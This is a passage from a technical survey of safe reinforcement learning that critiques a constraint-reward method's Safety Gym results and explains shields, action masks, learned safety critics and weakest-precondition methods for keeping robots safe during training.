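Suppose the grid robot is 30 moves from its target, the floor is dry and the whole route obeys the rule. Reaching the target earns 1 and ends the episode. If the robot goes there, it collects about 26.0 in compliance bonuses on the way and 0.7 for the target, after discounting, for a total of 26.8. If it stays where it is, it collects 100, so the best policy under this reward never reaches the target.

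This conclusion does not depend on the distance. Reaching the target ends the bonuses, and the lost bonuses are worth 99 at the moment of arrival, so going there is worthwhile only if the target's reward is more than 99.

Subtracting 1 for breaking the rule, instead of adding 1 for obeying it, removes the incentive to stand still. Standing still is then worth 0, and reaching the target is worth about 0.75. In episodes of fixed length, both versions favour the same policies, because their rewards differ by 1 on every step whatever the agent does. The choice between them matters when the agent's behaviour affects how long the episode lasts.

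A penalty can also backfire if an accident ends the episode. A robot that loses a little reward on every step, say for the energy it uses, may lose the least reward by crashing early and taking one penalty. The endless penalty in the analysis by Thomas and colleagues prevents this, because crashing no longer stops the losses.

Barez and colleagues describe their work as a solution for *outer alignment*, which means making the training objective match what the designer wants. The grid example is a reason to doubt this claim. Each part of the reward is correct by itself, since the target is good and unsafe cells are bad, but the sum favours a robot that does nothing.

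### The Cart-Pole experiment

The first experiment uses Cart-Pole, a standard exercise in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The rule limits the cart's position and the pole's angle. Barez and colleagues trained each agent for a million steps with networks that had 64 units per hidden layer. To make the task harder, they gave the accumulated reward only once every d steps, for several values of d.

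After every 400 steps of training, they saved the agent and tested it for 1,000 steps without further training. They ran 2,500 tests, for a total of 2.5 million test steps, more than twice the number of training steps. The violations they report come from these tests, which were frequent enough to give a fair picture of how safe the policy was at each stage but do not count the accidents that happened in training. They averaged the scores over ten copies of the agent and smoothed the curves.

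They conclude that even a simple constraint makes exploration safer and learning faster. They support this with curves comparing System III with PPO trained without a constraint, but give no violation counts for either agent in the text.

Cart-Pole is also a poor test of a safety rule. In the standard version, the agent's only reward is 1 for every step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on its track, so a rule about angle and position restates the task. Thomas and colleagues avoided this overlap in their walking-robot tasks. They removed the usual constant "alive bonus", which, like Cart-Pole's reward, continues until the robot falls over, so that the task reward would not encode the safety objective.

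The overlap suggests another explanation for the faster learning. If the compliance bonus arrived on every step while the task reward arrived late, the bonus gave the agent an earlier version of the same reward. Almost any immediate signal about the pole's angle might have had the same effect. Safety Gym provides a more informative experiment because safety and the task conflict there.

### The Safety Gym results

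Barez and colleagues tested the Point, Car and Doggo robots with static obstacles only and with both static and moving obstacles, using three random seeds per environment. They compared System III with PPO, TRPO and the Lagrangian versions of both. Their main table gives each method's overall return and "constraint satisfaction". A second table breaks these scores down by robot and obstacle type, so the average of a method's six entries should match its overall score.

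| Method | Return | Satisfaction | Return, average of six entries | Satisfaction, average of six entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.15 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| TRPO | 1.0 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| System III | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.95 |

On these figures, System III had a higher return and higher satisfaction than either Lagrangian method. The same was true for every combination of robot and obstacle type except Doggo with moving obstacles, where PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.88 and System III had 0.82. System III's satisfaction stayed between 0.93 and 0.96 throughout.

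The averages agree with the overall scores for every method except PPO-Lagrangian. Its overall return should be about 0.53 instead of 0.15, and its satisfaction about 0.65 instead of 0.83. The 0.83 may be a copying error, since TRPO-Lagrangian has the same number. If the detailed entries are right, the ranking doesn't change, but System III's return was about 1.4 times that of PPO-Lagrangian instead of five times, and its lead in satisfaction was 0.30 instead of 0.12.

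#### Two baselines that should have been alike

PPO and TRPO receive no information about cost, so there is little reason for one to be much safer than the other. Ray and colleagues found nearly identical cost rates for the two. In the System III experiments, however, TRPO's satisfaction was 0.42 and PPO's was 0.16. The gap was widest for Doggo with static obstacles, where TRPO scored 0.64 and PPO scored 0.08. In the 2019 results, by contrast, TRPO exceeded the cost limit on Doggo by more than PPO did.

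The returns are also surprisingly similar. TRPO's is 1.0 in five of the six entries and 0.99 in the sixth. In 2019, its return was 1.44 times PPO's on Point, 1.16 times on Car and 0.69 times on Doggo. Dividing every score by PPO's probably wouldn't give values so close to 1, so Barez and colleagues may have capped the scores or divided them by something else. They don't explain the normalisation, so it is unclear what System III's return of 0.75 is a fraction of.

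#### The walking robot

The results conflict most with earlier work on Doggo, the four-legged robot that has to learn to walk. In the System III experiments, PPO-Lagrangian reached 0.71 of the maximum return on Doggo with static obstacles and 0.88 with moving ones. TRPO-Lagrangian reached 0.69 and 0.67. Ray and colleagues found 0.0 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.054 for TRPO-Lagrangian, even though they trained Doggo for 100 million steps, ten times as long as the other robots.

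A looser cost limit could explain part of the difference, because a robot that is allowed more accidents has more freedom to learn to walk. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020), for instance, shows an experiment with Doggo on the Button task at a limit of 200 unsafe steps per episode, eight times the usual 25. Barez and colleagues don't state a limit. They also varied the obstacles instead of using the standard levels, so their environments may have been easier. Either choice would be legitimate, but without the details nobody can tell whether the baselines were trained to meet a standard comparable to System III's.

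#### What "satisfaction" measures

Barez and colleagues never define constraint satisfaction precisely, and it could mean at least three things. They introduce the column as constraint *violation*, meaning one minus satisfaction, but then say that 1 stands for full satisfaction.

- **The share of steps without a cost.** A score of 0.95 would then mean 50 unsafe steps in a 1,000-step episode, which is twice the usual limit. An agent that exactly met the limit of 25 would score 0.975 and beat System III. The other scores don't fit this reading, however. PPO's 0.16 would mean 840 unsafe steps per episode, whereas the cost curves from 2019 reach only about 300.
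- **The share of steps on which φ is true.** This fits better, because φ can require a wide margin around each hazard and so be false on many steps that have no cost. But it would favour System III, whose reward is for making φ true, over baselines that learned from a different signal.
- **The share of episodes within the cost limit.** A score of 0.95 would then mean that one episode in 20 went over the limit, by an unknown amount.

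It is also unclear when the measurements were taken, because the text refers to satisfaction "at evaluation" while the table captions refer to metrics "from training". A score for the finished agent would be weak evidence of how safely it explored during training.

#### A return without a task reward

Barez and colleagues write that in the Safety Gym experiments they gave the agent the compliance reward after each action, and that the task reward "is fully ignored". This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper, because the agent would then have had no reason to do the task. A robot that started outside every hazard and never moved would earn the maximum compliance reward if nothing ran into it, yet the table lists System III at 75% of the top return.

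For the Button task, φ also requires the robot to stay within a maximum distance of the goal button, but this requirement probably doesn't give the robot a reason to press anything. The maximum is the same one φ sets for hazards, and its name in the formula suggests that it is the greatest distance between two buttons. A limit that loose would only keep the robot in the right part of the arena.

In the table, System III has a lower return than PPO, although its satisfaction is 0.95 and PPO's is 0.16. If the return included the compliance reward, System III's should be far higher than PPO's, unless satisfaction measures something quite different from that reward.

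The sentence may be wrong, and the agent may have received both rewards, as the method's definition requires. In that case, the incentive to stand still would be weaker in these tests than in the grid, because Safety Gym's episodes have a fixed length and a robot can't prolong them. The results would then show that a rule can be added to a task with a modest loss of return. But the published description doesn't make clear which rewards the agent received to produce the table. If the sentence is right, the agent did most of a task for which it received no reward, which would need an explanation.

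#### Missing comparisons

Barez and colleagues claim that System III acts safely after a small amount of interaction. This claim matters most for unsafe exploration, but they report no cost rate, curve of violations over time or number of training steps for Safety Gym.

The experiments also don't isolate the effect of the rule. System III's policy learns with A3C, while the baselines use PPO or TRPO, and the paper has no results for A3C without the rule. It also has none for a version that evaluates φ on the real next state, which would show whether the forward model helps. The formula may have used exact positions that the baselines didn't have, which would make the comparison unfair, a problem that affects any written rule in Safety Gym.

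Finally, every result uses a bonus of 1. Testing several bonuses, and several cost limits for the Lagrangian methods, would show how much return each method loses as safety improves. The results cover only one setting for each method, so they don't show whether TRPO-Lagrangian would match System III's satisfaction at a stricter limit, or what its return would then be.

A replication could resolve most of these questions with fairly little work, since the method adds only a small network and a formula to a standard algorithm. Nobody appears to have published one, released code for the original experiments, or built directly on the method.

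## Blocking unsafe actions when the dangers can be modelled in advance

System III lets the robot carry out an action even if the predicted result breaks the rule. A shield blocks such an action, so it can prevent even the first accident if its designer can describe the danger in advance.

### A shield for a water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues explain their shield using a hot-water tank as an example. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve, and its task is to use as little heating energy as possible. How the energy needed depends on the water level is unknown, so the agent has to learn it by trial.

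The dangers, however, are known. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

When the tank holds 95 litres, no rule is broken, but opening the valve could make an overflow unavoidable. The valve would have to stay open for three seconds, and if 6 litres flow in and none flow out, the level reaches 101 litres. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres. Similarly, three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, so the shield forbids closing it below 4 litres.

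Nobody has to work out these two limits by hand. A program derives them as follows:

1. It turns the rule into a finite automaton, like the one that tracked the submarine's deadline. A second automaton describes which changes in water level are possible, without saying how likely they are.
2. It pairs the states of the two automata, which gives 602 pairs for the tank.
3. It treats each pair as a position in a game. The environment picks any observation that the model allows, and the system answers with an action. The system loses if it ever reaches a position that breaks the rule.
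4. It crosses out the losing positions. It then crosses out every position where the environment can pick an observation that leaves the system with no action except those leading to crossed-out positions. It repeats this until nothing changes.

The remaining positions form the *winning region*, W, from which the system can stay safe for ever. At position g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions

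$$A_{\text{safe}}(g,l) = \{a : \delta(g,l,a) \in W\},$$

where δ gives the next position.

A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of permitted actions to choose from. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action if it isn't on the list. The agent can also rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked one it permits.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with such a shield obeys the rule from the first step of training, whatever learning algorithm it uses, and that the shield always allows at least one action. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the model, taking it could lead to a violation whatever the agent did afterwards.

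The proofs require a model that covers everything the real environment can do, except what is irrelevant to the rule. The tank's shield, for example, needs no model of the heater. The starting position must also lie in the winning region, since otherwise no shield can guarantee safety.

#### When the model is wrong

Suppose the water pressure rises and 3 litres flow in per second. The shield still allows the agent to open the valve at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 102.

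The shield may also stop working altogether. The system only has to be safe in environments that match the model, so it wins the game as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. Every action then counts as winning, and the shield permits them all. After one second of unexpected inflow, it would let the agent open the valve of a full tank. An engineer should make the program raise an alarm or switch to a fixed safe procedure as soon as the environment departs from the model.

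A more cautious model makes this less likely but restricts the agent more. If the designer allows for an inflow of 4 litres per second, the tank can gain 12 litres in three seconds, so the shield has to forbid opening the valve when the tank holds more than 87 litres. If the most efficient water level is between 87 and 93 litres, the agent may be unable to keep the tank there, even if the pressure never rises.

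### Blocking actions without looking ahead

A much simpler shield can work from a list of forbidden moves. *Don't do it* (Nikonova, Xue and Renz, 2022) gives such lists for five games. In Freeway, where the agent crosses a busy road, one rule forbids moving up when a car is close and directly above it. The program reads the objects' positions from the game's memory, so it doesn't need a camera or a model of the traffic.

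The agent estimates the return of each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. With probability ε, it explores by taking a random action instead. *Guided exploration* applies the rules only to the random actions, while *full guidance* applies them to every action and replaces any forbidden one with a random permitted one.

Deaths and collisions during training fell in all five games. The agents also reached higher scores, as these maximum rewards show:

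| Game | No rules | Guided exploration | Full guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroad | −0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Freeway | 27.3 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Frostbite | 358 | 490 | 470 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,780 | 3,558 | 3,820 |
| Space Invaders | 1,155 | 1,470 | 1,670 |

Nikonova and colleagues chose games in which an agent has to stay safe to do well, so a rule that keeps the agent alive also helps it score. This makes the higher scores less surprising. In a task where the fastest route is dangerous, the same kind of rule could lower the return.

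The rules did not prevent all accidents, and in some games they reduced them only slightly. Nikonova and colleagues attribute this to rules that cover only the next step. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, an agent can walk into a corridor that ghosts then close off at both ends. Each step into the corridor obeys the rules, but eventually the rules forbid every move. The program then picks at random from all the moves, including the worst.

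The tank's shield avoids this situation by blocking actions that lead into such a corridor. A designer without a model can at least decide what happens when no permitted action remains. If some accidents are worse than others, choosing the least harmful action is better than choosing at random.

### Checking actions from camera images

The positions these rules need are easy to get in a simulator, but a real robot has to find them with its sensors. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents VSRL, a method that gets them from images. The method has two parts, both built before the agent starts to explore.

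The first part is an object detector, a network that finds the objects relevant to safety. A program makes the detector's training images by pasting a picture of each object onto a background in many positions and orientations. One picture per object and one background were enough in the experiments. The detector does not need to find objects that matter only for the reward, because the policy receives the whole image.

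The other part is a monitor that classifies each action as safe or unsafe, given the detected positions. An engineer writes equations for how the robot and the hazards move, together with a loose description of safe behaviour, such as braking when too close. KeYmaera X, a program that checks mathematical proofs about moving systems, then proves that any controller fitting the description stays safe. If the monitor rejects the agent's proposed action, VSRL replaces it with a random safe one.

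A robot driving straight at a fixed obstacle shows what such a monitor has to calculate. Suppose it moves at speed v, can brake at rate b and chooses a new acceleration a every T seconds. The detector may misjudge the distance by up to ε. Accelerating is safe if the detected distance is greater than

$$\varepsilon + vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 + \frac{(v+aT)^2}{2b} .$$

The middle terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last term is the distance then needed to stop. With v = 2 metres per second, a = 1, b = 4, T = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the total is 2.01 metres. At a detected distance of 1.95 metres, the monitor rejects the acceleration, which it would have accepted if the detector were perfect.

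The tests compared VSRL with PPO, the same algorithm without the monitor, in four simple environments:

- **XO:** the agent collects X symbols and avoids O symbols.
- **Cruise control:** a car follows another without hitting it or falling too far behind.
- **Goal finding:** the agent drives to a target, as in Safety Gym's Goal task, but hitting an obstacle ends the episode.
- **Messes:** the agent earns reward for cleaning up. Hitting an obstacle creates new messes, so an agent can cause accidents in order to clean up after them.

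| Environment | Reward, PPO | Reward, VSRL | Unsafe actions, PPO | Unsafe actions, VSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XO | 10.5 | 10.5 | 7,500 | 0 |
| Cruise control | 529 | 967 | 13,983 | 0 |
| Goal finding | 0.233 | 0.228 | 3,733 | 0 |
| Messes | −0.25 | −0.225 | 3,819 | 0 |

The counts of unsafe actions cover the whole of training, so these zeros are direct evidence of safe exploration. The rewards are weaker evidence because neither agent learned goal finding or cleaning well. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much reward an agent loses by giving up a dangerous strategy that earns a lot of it.

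The zeros also depend on several assumptions. The equations must be correct, the robot must start in a safe state, every state it can reach through safe actions must offer another safe action, and the detector must locate *every* relevant object to within ε.

A missed object violates that last assumption whatever the value of ε, because the monitor can't apply the rule to an object the detector hasn't found. The test environments' simple graphics made such an error unlikely. A robot in a cluttered warehouse would need statistical evidence that its detector seldom misses anything, so the guarantee for the whole system would also be statistical at best.

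### Weighting actions by their probability of being safe

Both the tank's shield and VSRL's monitor sort actions into safe and unsafe, which leaves them no good way to handle an obstacle that is only probably there. Yang and colleagues therefore use the probability that each action is safe. Their *probabilistic logic shield* multiplies the policy's probability for each action by that number, then rescales the results to add up to 1:

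$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{P(\text{safe} \mid s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b} P(\text{safe} \mid s,b)\,\pi(b \mid s)} .$$

Suppose the policy gives three actions the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their probabilities of being safe are 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. Multiplying each action's two probabilities gives 0.10, 0.27 and 0.20, which add up to 0.57. Dividing by 0.57 gives a new policy of about 0.18, 0.47 and 0.35, so the most dangerous action goes from the most likely to the least likely.

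The sum of the products, 0.57, is also the original policy's probability of acting safely. For the new policy the probability is

$$0.175 \times 0.2 + 0.474 \times 0.9 + 0.351 \times 1.0 \approx 0.81 .$$

The shield never lowers the probability of acting safely if the safety estimates are right. If p is the probability that a particular action is safe, and actions are drawn from the original policy, then that policy acts safely with probability 𝔼[p] and the shielded one with probability 𝔼[p²]/𝔼[p]. The shielded value is at least as large because 𝔼[p²] is never smaller than 𝔼[p]².

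The safety probabilities come from a small logic program. In one example, a network estimates from a camera image that there is an obstacle in front of a car with probability 0.8. Under one rule, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.28. The designer has to supply rules like this one but not a full model of the traffic.

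#### The remaining danger

Because of this flexibility, the agent can still take dangerous actions. In the example with three actions, 19% of its choices would still be unsafe. On the slippery bridge, the shield raises the safety of a random policy from 0.6 to 0.89, whereas forbidding the sideways moves would raise it to 0.94.

Rescaling also does not account for danger that all actions share. If every action has a 0.1 chance of being safe, the shield leaves the policy unchanged, and if every action is certain to be unsafe, the formula divides by zero. A designer could instead block any action whose risk exceeds a threshold, but would then have to choose the threshold and decide what to do when every action exceeds it.

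#### Training through the shield

When an ordinary shield replaces actions, the agent may update its policy as though it had chosen the replacements itself. Yang and colleagues avoid this by training on π⁺, the policy that controls the robot. They can do this because the formula is differentiable, so gradients can pass through the shield to the network.

But the reward can still encourage a dangerous action if the shield has only made it less likely, not forbidden it. To counter this, they add a safety loss, the semantic loss calculated from π⁺. For the policy with three actions, it is −ln 0.81, or about 0.21.

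Yang and colleagues report that the combined method learned safer and more rewarding policies than other shielding techniques, and that neither the shield nor the loss was sufficient alone. Consistent with this, adding the shield to the loss cut violations during training by about a quarter in their comparison with perfect sensors. Two later papers used their shield as a baseline and reported less favourable results.

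### Learning which actions the rule allows

*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) presents a method for cases where a designer knows the rule but can't tell the program how to recognise, in an image, the facts that the rule mentions. In Sudoku, for instance, a player may write a 1 in a cell only if the same row and column contain no other 1, a condition called the action's *precondition*. To check this precondition, the program has to know which digits are on the board, and in the hardest version the board is a picture of handwritten digits.

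A network learns to describe the board without labelled digits, using a single yes or no after each move indicating whether the move broke a constraint. A compiled logical circuit gives probability zero to impossible descriptions, such as two digits in one cell. The program then takes the most probable description, sets the probability of every action that fails its precondition to zero and rescales the rest. This filter is called an *action mask*.

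Han and colleagues tested the method on 16 puzzles of four types, with five random seeds each. The violation rate is the share of episodes that contain at least one illegal move. These are the results for the largest puzzle of each type, and for graph colouring the last of four:

| Puzzle | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | Probabilistic logic shield | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 18.3% | 4.3% |
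| Ten queens | 100% | 100% | 98.2% | 1.5% |
| Graph colouring | 100% | 100% | 11.2% | 0.2% |
| Visual Sudoku, 5 × 5 | 100% | 100% | 53.7% | 2.5% |

On each of the 16 puzzles, the learned mask's rate was between 0.1% and 6.1%, and its reward was the highest or tied for the highest.

The probabilistic shield's rates look worse partly because a single illegal move makes the whole episode count as a violation. If an episode has 25 moves and each is illegal with probability 0.8%, about 18% of episodes contain a violation. This scoring is fair for a puzzle, and would also be fair for a robot that must never hit anyone, but it exaggerates the difference between the two methods' individual moves.

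The learned mask cannot prevent the first violations, because it learns from them. Han and colleagues acknowledge that it works less well early in training, before the network has learned to describe the board. But it needs fewer mistakes than a penalty would. When they trained agents on a single illegal move, PPO-Lagrangian, the penalty method, made only that move less likely, while the learned mask made four moves that break the same rule less likely.

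The mask also doesn't account for uncertainty. If the network gives only a 51% probability that a cell's row contains no other 1, the program may treat the move as legal despite a 49% chance that it is illegal. This hardly matters in a puzzle, but near a person, the weighting that Yang and colleagues use would at least make such an uncertain action less likely.

### Comparing three places for the same rule

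Most papers compare agents that use a rule in one way with agents that don't have the rule, so they don't show whether it would have worked as well if applied elsewhere. *Managing Action Preconditions in Neuro-Symbolic RL* (Oswald, Deuser and Bräunl, 2026) applies the same preconditions in three places. They cover actions that change the world, such as picking up a key or closing a gripper, and leave movement to the policy.

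- The **verifier** applies the rule only after training. It blocks an action whose precondition is false and triggers one whose precondition is true, if there is only one such action.
- The **enforcer** does this during training as well, so the agent learns only how to move.
- The **learner** trains part of the network to imitate the rule, and nothing checks its actions afterwards.

The experiments used three tasks. In the first, an agent in a maze has to find a key in a box, unlock a door, put down the key and pick up a ball. In the second, a robot arm lifts a cube to a target. In the third, a taxi collects and delivers passengers on a map of Astoria in New York. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

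| Placement | Maze | Robot arm | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 88.8% | about 97% | not tested |
| Verifier | 90.0% | about 97% | 70.8% |
| Enforcer | 98.2% | about 97% | 68.4% |
| Learner | 93.8% | about 97% | 64.0% |

The enforcer did best in the maze, and its results varied by only ±0.3 percentage points, compared with ±6 to 8 for the others. The verifier's gain of 1.2 points is well within the variation between runs. With the robot arm, the enforcer and the learner reached the final success rate in about 100,000 steps, compared with 250,000 without the rule. On the taxi task, the gap between the verifier and the enforcer is too small to mean much. The learner did worst, despite six times as much training.

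This is nearly the right experiment for choosing where a safety rule should act, but it measures success rather than harm. Besides blocking actions, the enforcer closes the gripper as soon as the conditions are right, so part of its advantage comes from performing some of the task for the agent.

If the predicates are correct, the verifier and the enforcer never perform an action whose precondition is false, but the learner can because its copy of the rule is approximate. However, the verifier gives no protection during training, so only the enforcer would prevent unsafe exploration from the start.

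### Dangers several steps ahead

Preconditions describe the present moment, as do the game rules that failed in Ms. Pac-Man. The tank's shield accounts for later danger, but it needs a model to do so. Yang and colleagues can include several future steps in their logic program, but the calculation quickly slows down as steps are added. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026) instead learn the long-term risk from experience.

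Their agent chooses between *options*, which are fixed routines that last for several steps. In their simulated city there are four, and each drives the agent to the next junction in one direction. The safety of an option o from state s is the probability that every step along the way is safe:

$$P(\text{safe} \mid s,o) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe} \mid s_t,a_t)\Big] .$$

$T_o$ is the number of steps the option takes. If it takes ten steps and each is safe with probability 0.98, the whole option is safe with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. The shield then reweights the four options by these probabilities, as Yang and colleagues reweight single actions.

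Calculating the average exactly would require a model of the city, so a network called the *safety critic* estimates it. After each step, the program multiplies the probability that the step was safe by the critic's estimate for the rest of the option, or by 1 if the option has ended. It then moves the previous estimate towards the result. Suppose the critic's estimate for an option was 0.80, the first step was safe with probability 0.98, and the estimate for the rest is 0.70. The result is 0.98 × 0.70 ≈ 0.69, so the estimate for the option falls from 0.80 towards 0.69. Over repeated updates, a danger near the end of the route gradually lowers the estimates back to its beginning.

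Ascari and colleagues trained agents on two maps for 500,000 steps, with ten seeds. On the large map, pedestrians block the shortest route at school time and a military zone is always forbidden, so the safe route is a long detour. The smaller map has *inertia*, meaning that with probability 0.3 the agent repeats its last move instead of the one it chose.

A one-step shield can fail when its model is wrong, for example because it ignores inertia. The logic program treats stopping as always safe. If an agent is driving towards a pedestrian in the next cell and chooses to stop, the shield allows it, but with probability 0.3 the agent keeps driving and hits the pedestrian. The critic learns from the agent's past moves, so its estimates can reflect inertia even though the rule omits it.

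The table shows how much option shielding reduced violations on the smaller map, where all the agents learned the task. "Pretrained" means the critic learned from separately collected data before the policy started training.

| Compared with | Critic learned during training | Pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|
| One-step probabilistic shield | 75% fewer | 98% fewer |
| Options with a penalty for violations | 79% fewer | 99% fewer |
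| Options with a Lagrange multiplier | 80% fewer | 99% fewer |

On the large map, the agent with the one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. An agent that chose single actions without a shield also failed, so the shield may not be the cause. Options make a distant goal much easier to find. Among the agents that used options and reached the goal, the one shielded with a critic learned during training had 83% fewer violations than the one trained with the Lagrangian method. The Lagrangian method had about 770 violations in tuning runs, so an 83% reduction would still leave roughly 130.

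The figures for the pretrained critic call for some caution because collecting data about dangerous routes may itself cause accidents, and Ascari and colleagues don't state whether their totals include any from that phase. This would not matter if the data came from a simulator. For a robot that has to learn in the real world, the figures for a critic learned during training are the better guide. Both sets of figures also depend on perfect sensors, correct rules and options designed in advance.

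### Removing the shield

An agent trained safely behind a shield may be dangerous without it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe how this can happen when a shield replaces the agent's actions. Suppose the agent controlling the water tank proposes opening the valve at 95 litres, and the shield keeps it closed. If training assigns the resulting reward to the proposed action, the agent learns to value opening the valve as much as leaving it closed, and has no reason to stop proposing it.

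Training can instead punish the agent for proposing the unsafe action. The agent then learns that opening the valve is a mistake without flooding the tank. But it isn't guaranteed to learn this for every state, so Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield must stay on after training in both cases.

The guided exploration in *Don't do it* has the same weakness during training. It removes forbidden actions from the agent's random choices, so the agent rarely learns their consequences. But nothing checks the agent's choice when it picks the action with the highest estimated return, and its estimates for forbidden actions may be little more than guesses. Full guidance removes forbidden actions from these choices as well.

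Reweighting and masking don't solve the problem either, even though both methods train the policy through the shield. A network computes a score $z_a$ for each action, and the shielded probability is

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) = \frac{p_a\,e^{z_a}}{\sum_b p_b\,e^{z_b}},$$

where $p_a$ is the probability that the action is safe. If $p_b$ is zero for some action b, its score drops out of the formula. Neither the reward nor the safety loss on π⁺ then gives any direct reason to lower that score. The network might assign 0.9 to a fatal action and 0.1 to a safe one, and with the shield on, the agent would take the safe one every time. Without the shield, it would take the fatal action nine times out of ten.

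The simplest answer is to keep the shield, but this isn't always practical. VSRL's object detector, for example, adds computation to every step. A designer who plans to remove the shield can apply the semantic loss to the network's own probabilities as well as to the shielded ones, which lowers the score of a fatal action. That loss makes unsafe actions rare but doesn't rule them out, so the designer should also turn the shield off in a simulator and count the violations before turning it off on a real robot.

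## Blocking unsafe actions when the dangers must be learned

The water tank's shield relied on a model that an engineer could write before training, but often nobody can write one. The designer of a delivery robot may know the exact rule, such as "keep 0.5 metres from people", without knowing how far the robot slides on a wet floor. The robot can find out by braking on wet floors, but some of those trials will break the rule. A shield that learns from experience therefore has the least information when the agent is most likely to have an accident.

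### Working backwards from the rule

SPICE, the method introduced in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig, 2023), reduces the number of dangerous trials by learning only how the robot moves from one step to the next. Safe driving can supply much of the data for that. A program then calculates which actions would break the safety rule. Shields that train a safety critic, by contrast, need examples of accidents to learn from.

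The calculation uses a *weakest precondition*, the least restrictive condition on a program's input that guarantees a given condition on its output. If a program adds 1 to x and the result must be above 0, the weakest precondition is x > −1. In SPICE, the program is the learned forward model, its input is a state and an action, and the condition on its output is the safety rule.

Take a car that must not cross a stop line. In each one-second step it travels at its present speed v, and then its speed changes by the chosen acceleration a, which lies between −2 and 2. The model for the distance d to the line is

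$$d' = d - v, \qquad v' = v + a .$$

The car is 10 metres from the line at a speed of 3, and the shield checks three steps ahead. Substituting the model into the rule one step at a time gives distances of 7, then 4 − a₀, then 1 − 2a₀ − a₁. If the model's distance can be wrong by 0.1 metres per step, the shield assumes the worst and subtracts 0.3 from the last of these. The rule becomes a condition on the next two actions:

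$$2a_0 + a_1 \le 0.7 .$$

Since the car can brake at −2 on the second step, any a₀ up to 1.35 is acceptable now. If the policy proposes 1, the shield leaves the action unchanged, but it *projects* a proposed 2 onto the permitted range by replacing it with the closest permitted action, 1.35.

A real robot's motion is more complicated, so SPICE replaces the learned model with a linear approximation around the current state, plus an error margin. It also divides the safe area into regions with straight edges and requires the robot to stay inside one region for the whole look-ahead. This keeps the formula short but forbids some safe routes. The robot can still drive around a corner if two regions overlap there, because it can switch regions in the overlap.

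#### Where the look-ahead ends

Looking three steps ahead is not enough for the car in the example. If it accelerates at 1.35, it is 7 metres from the line one second later with a speed of 4.35. Even at full braking, it travels 4.35, 2.35 and 0.35 metres in the next three steps, or 7.05 metres in total, and crosses the line. The shield would detect this one step too late, when no permitted sequence of actions remained. Looking four steps ahead would have limited the first acceleration to 1.2.

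The safety theorem for SPICE excludes such cases by assuming that a permitted sequence exists at every step. Under that assumption, if the model's error exceeds its margin with probability at most δ on each step, the robot is safe after i steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁱ, for any i within the look-ahead. With δ = 0.01 and five steps, this bound is about 95%. A longer look-ahead would catch more dangers, but the linear approximation becomes less accurate farther from the present state.

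#### Violations during training

Anderson and colleagues counted safety violations throughout training. They compared SPICE with CPO, which has no shield, and with CSC-MBPO, a version of SPICE that uses a safety critic instead of the weakest precondition.

| Task | CPO | CSC-MBPO | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 684 | 137 | 286 |
| Car racing | 2,047 | 1,047 | 1,169 |
| Mountain car | 2,374 | 2,389 | 6 |
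| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, noisy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road, 2D | 103 | 64 | 41 |
| Road, 2D, noisy | 286 | 37 | 31 |
| Obstacle | 708 | 124 | 2 |
| Obstacle 2 | 5,592 | 1,773 | 1,861 |
| Pendulum | 1,933 | 2,610 | 1,211 |

Anderson and colleagues report that, overall, SPICE had 89% fewer violations than CPO and 73% fewer than CSC-MBPO. Both figures are geometric means of the ratios for individual tasks, and the second depends almost entirely on mountain car and the first obstacle task. On the other six tasks with any violations, SPICE had only about 8% fewer violations than CSC-MBPO by the same calculation. SPICE had more violations than CSC-MBPO on three tasks, which Anderson and colleagues attribute to the linear approximation and the short look-ahead.

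SPICE earned about the same return as CSC-MBPO and in most cases came close to CPO's. The comparison suggests that a known rule and a learned model of motion can spare an agent many of the accidents it would otherwise have to learn from. But SPICE still committed more than a thousand violations on each of three tasks, while VSRL, the shield with engineer-written equations of motion, had none on its own tasks.

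### A backup policy that can take over

RECREG, Goodall and Belardinelli's method, trains two policies at once. The *task policy* learns to earn reward, and the *backup policy* learns only to avoid breaking the rule. When the task policy proposes an action, the program estimates the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and then follows the backup policy. If this probability is below a threshold, the agent takes the proposed action; otherwise, the backup policy chooses the action.

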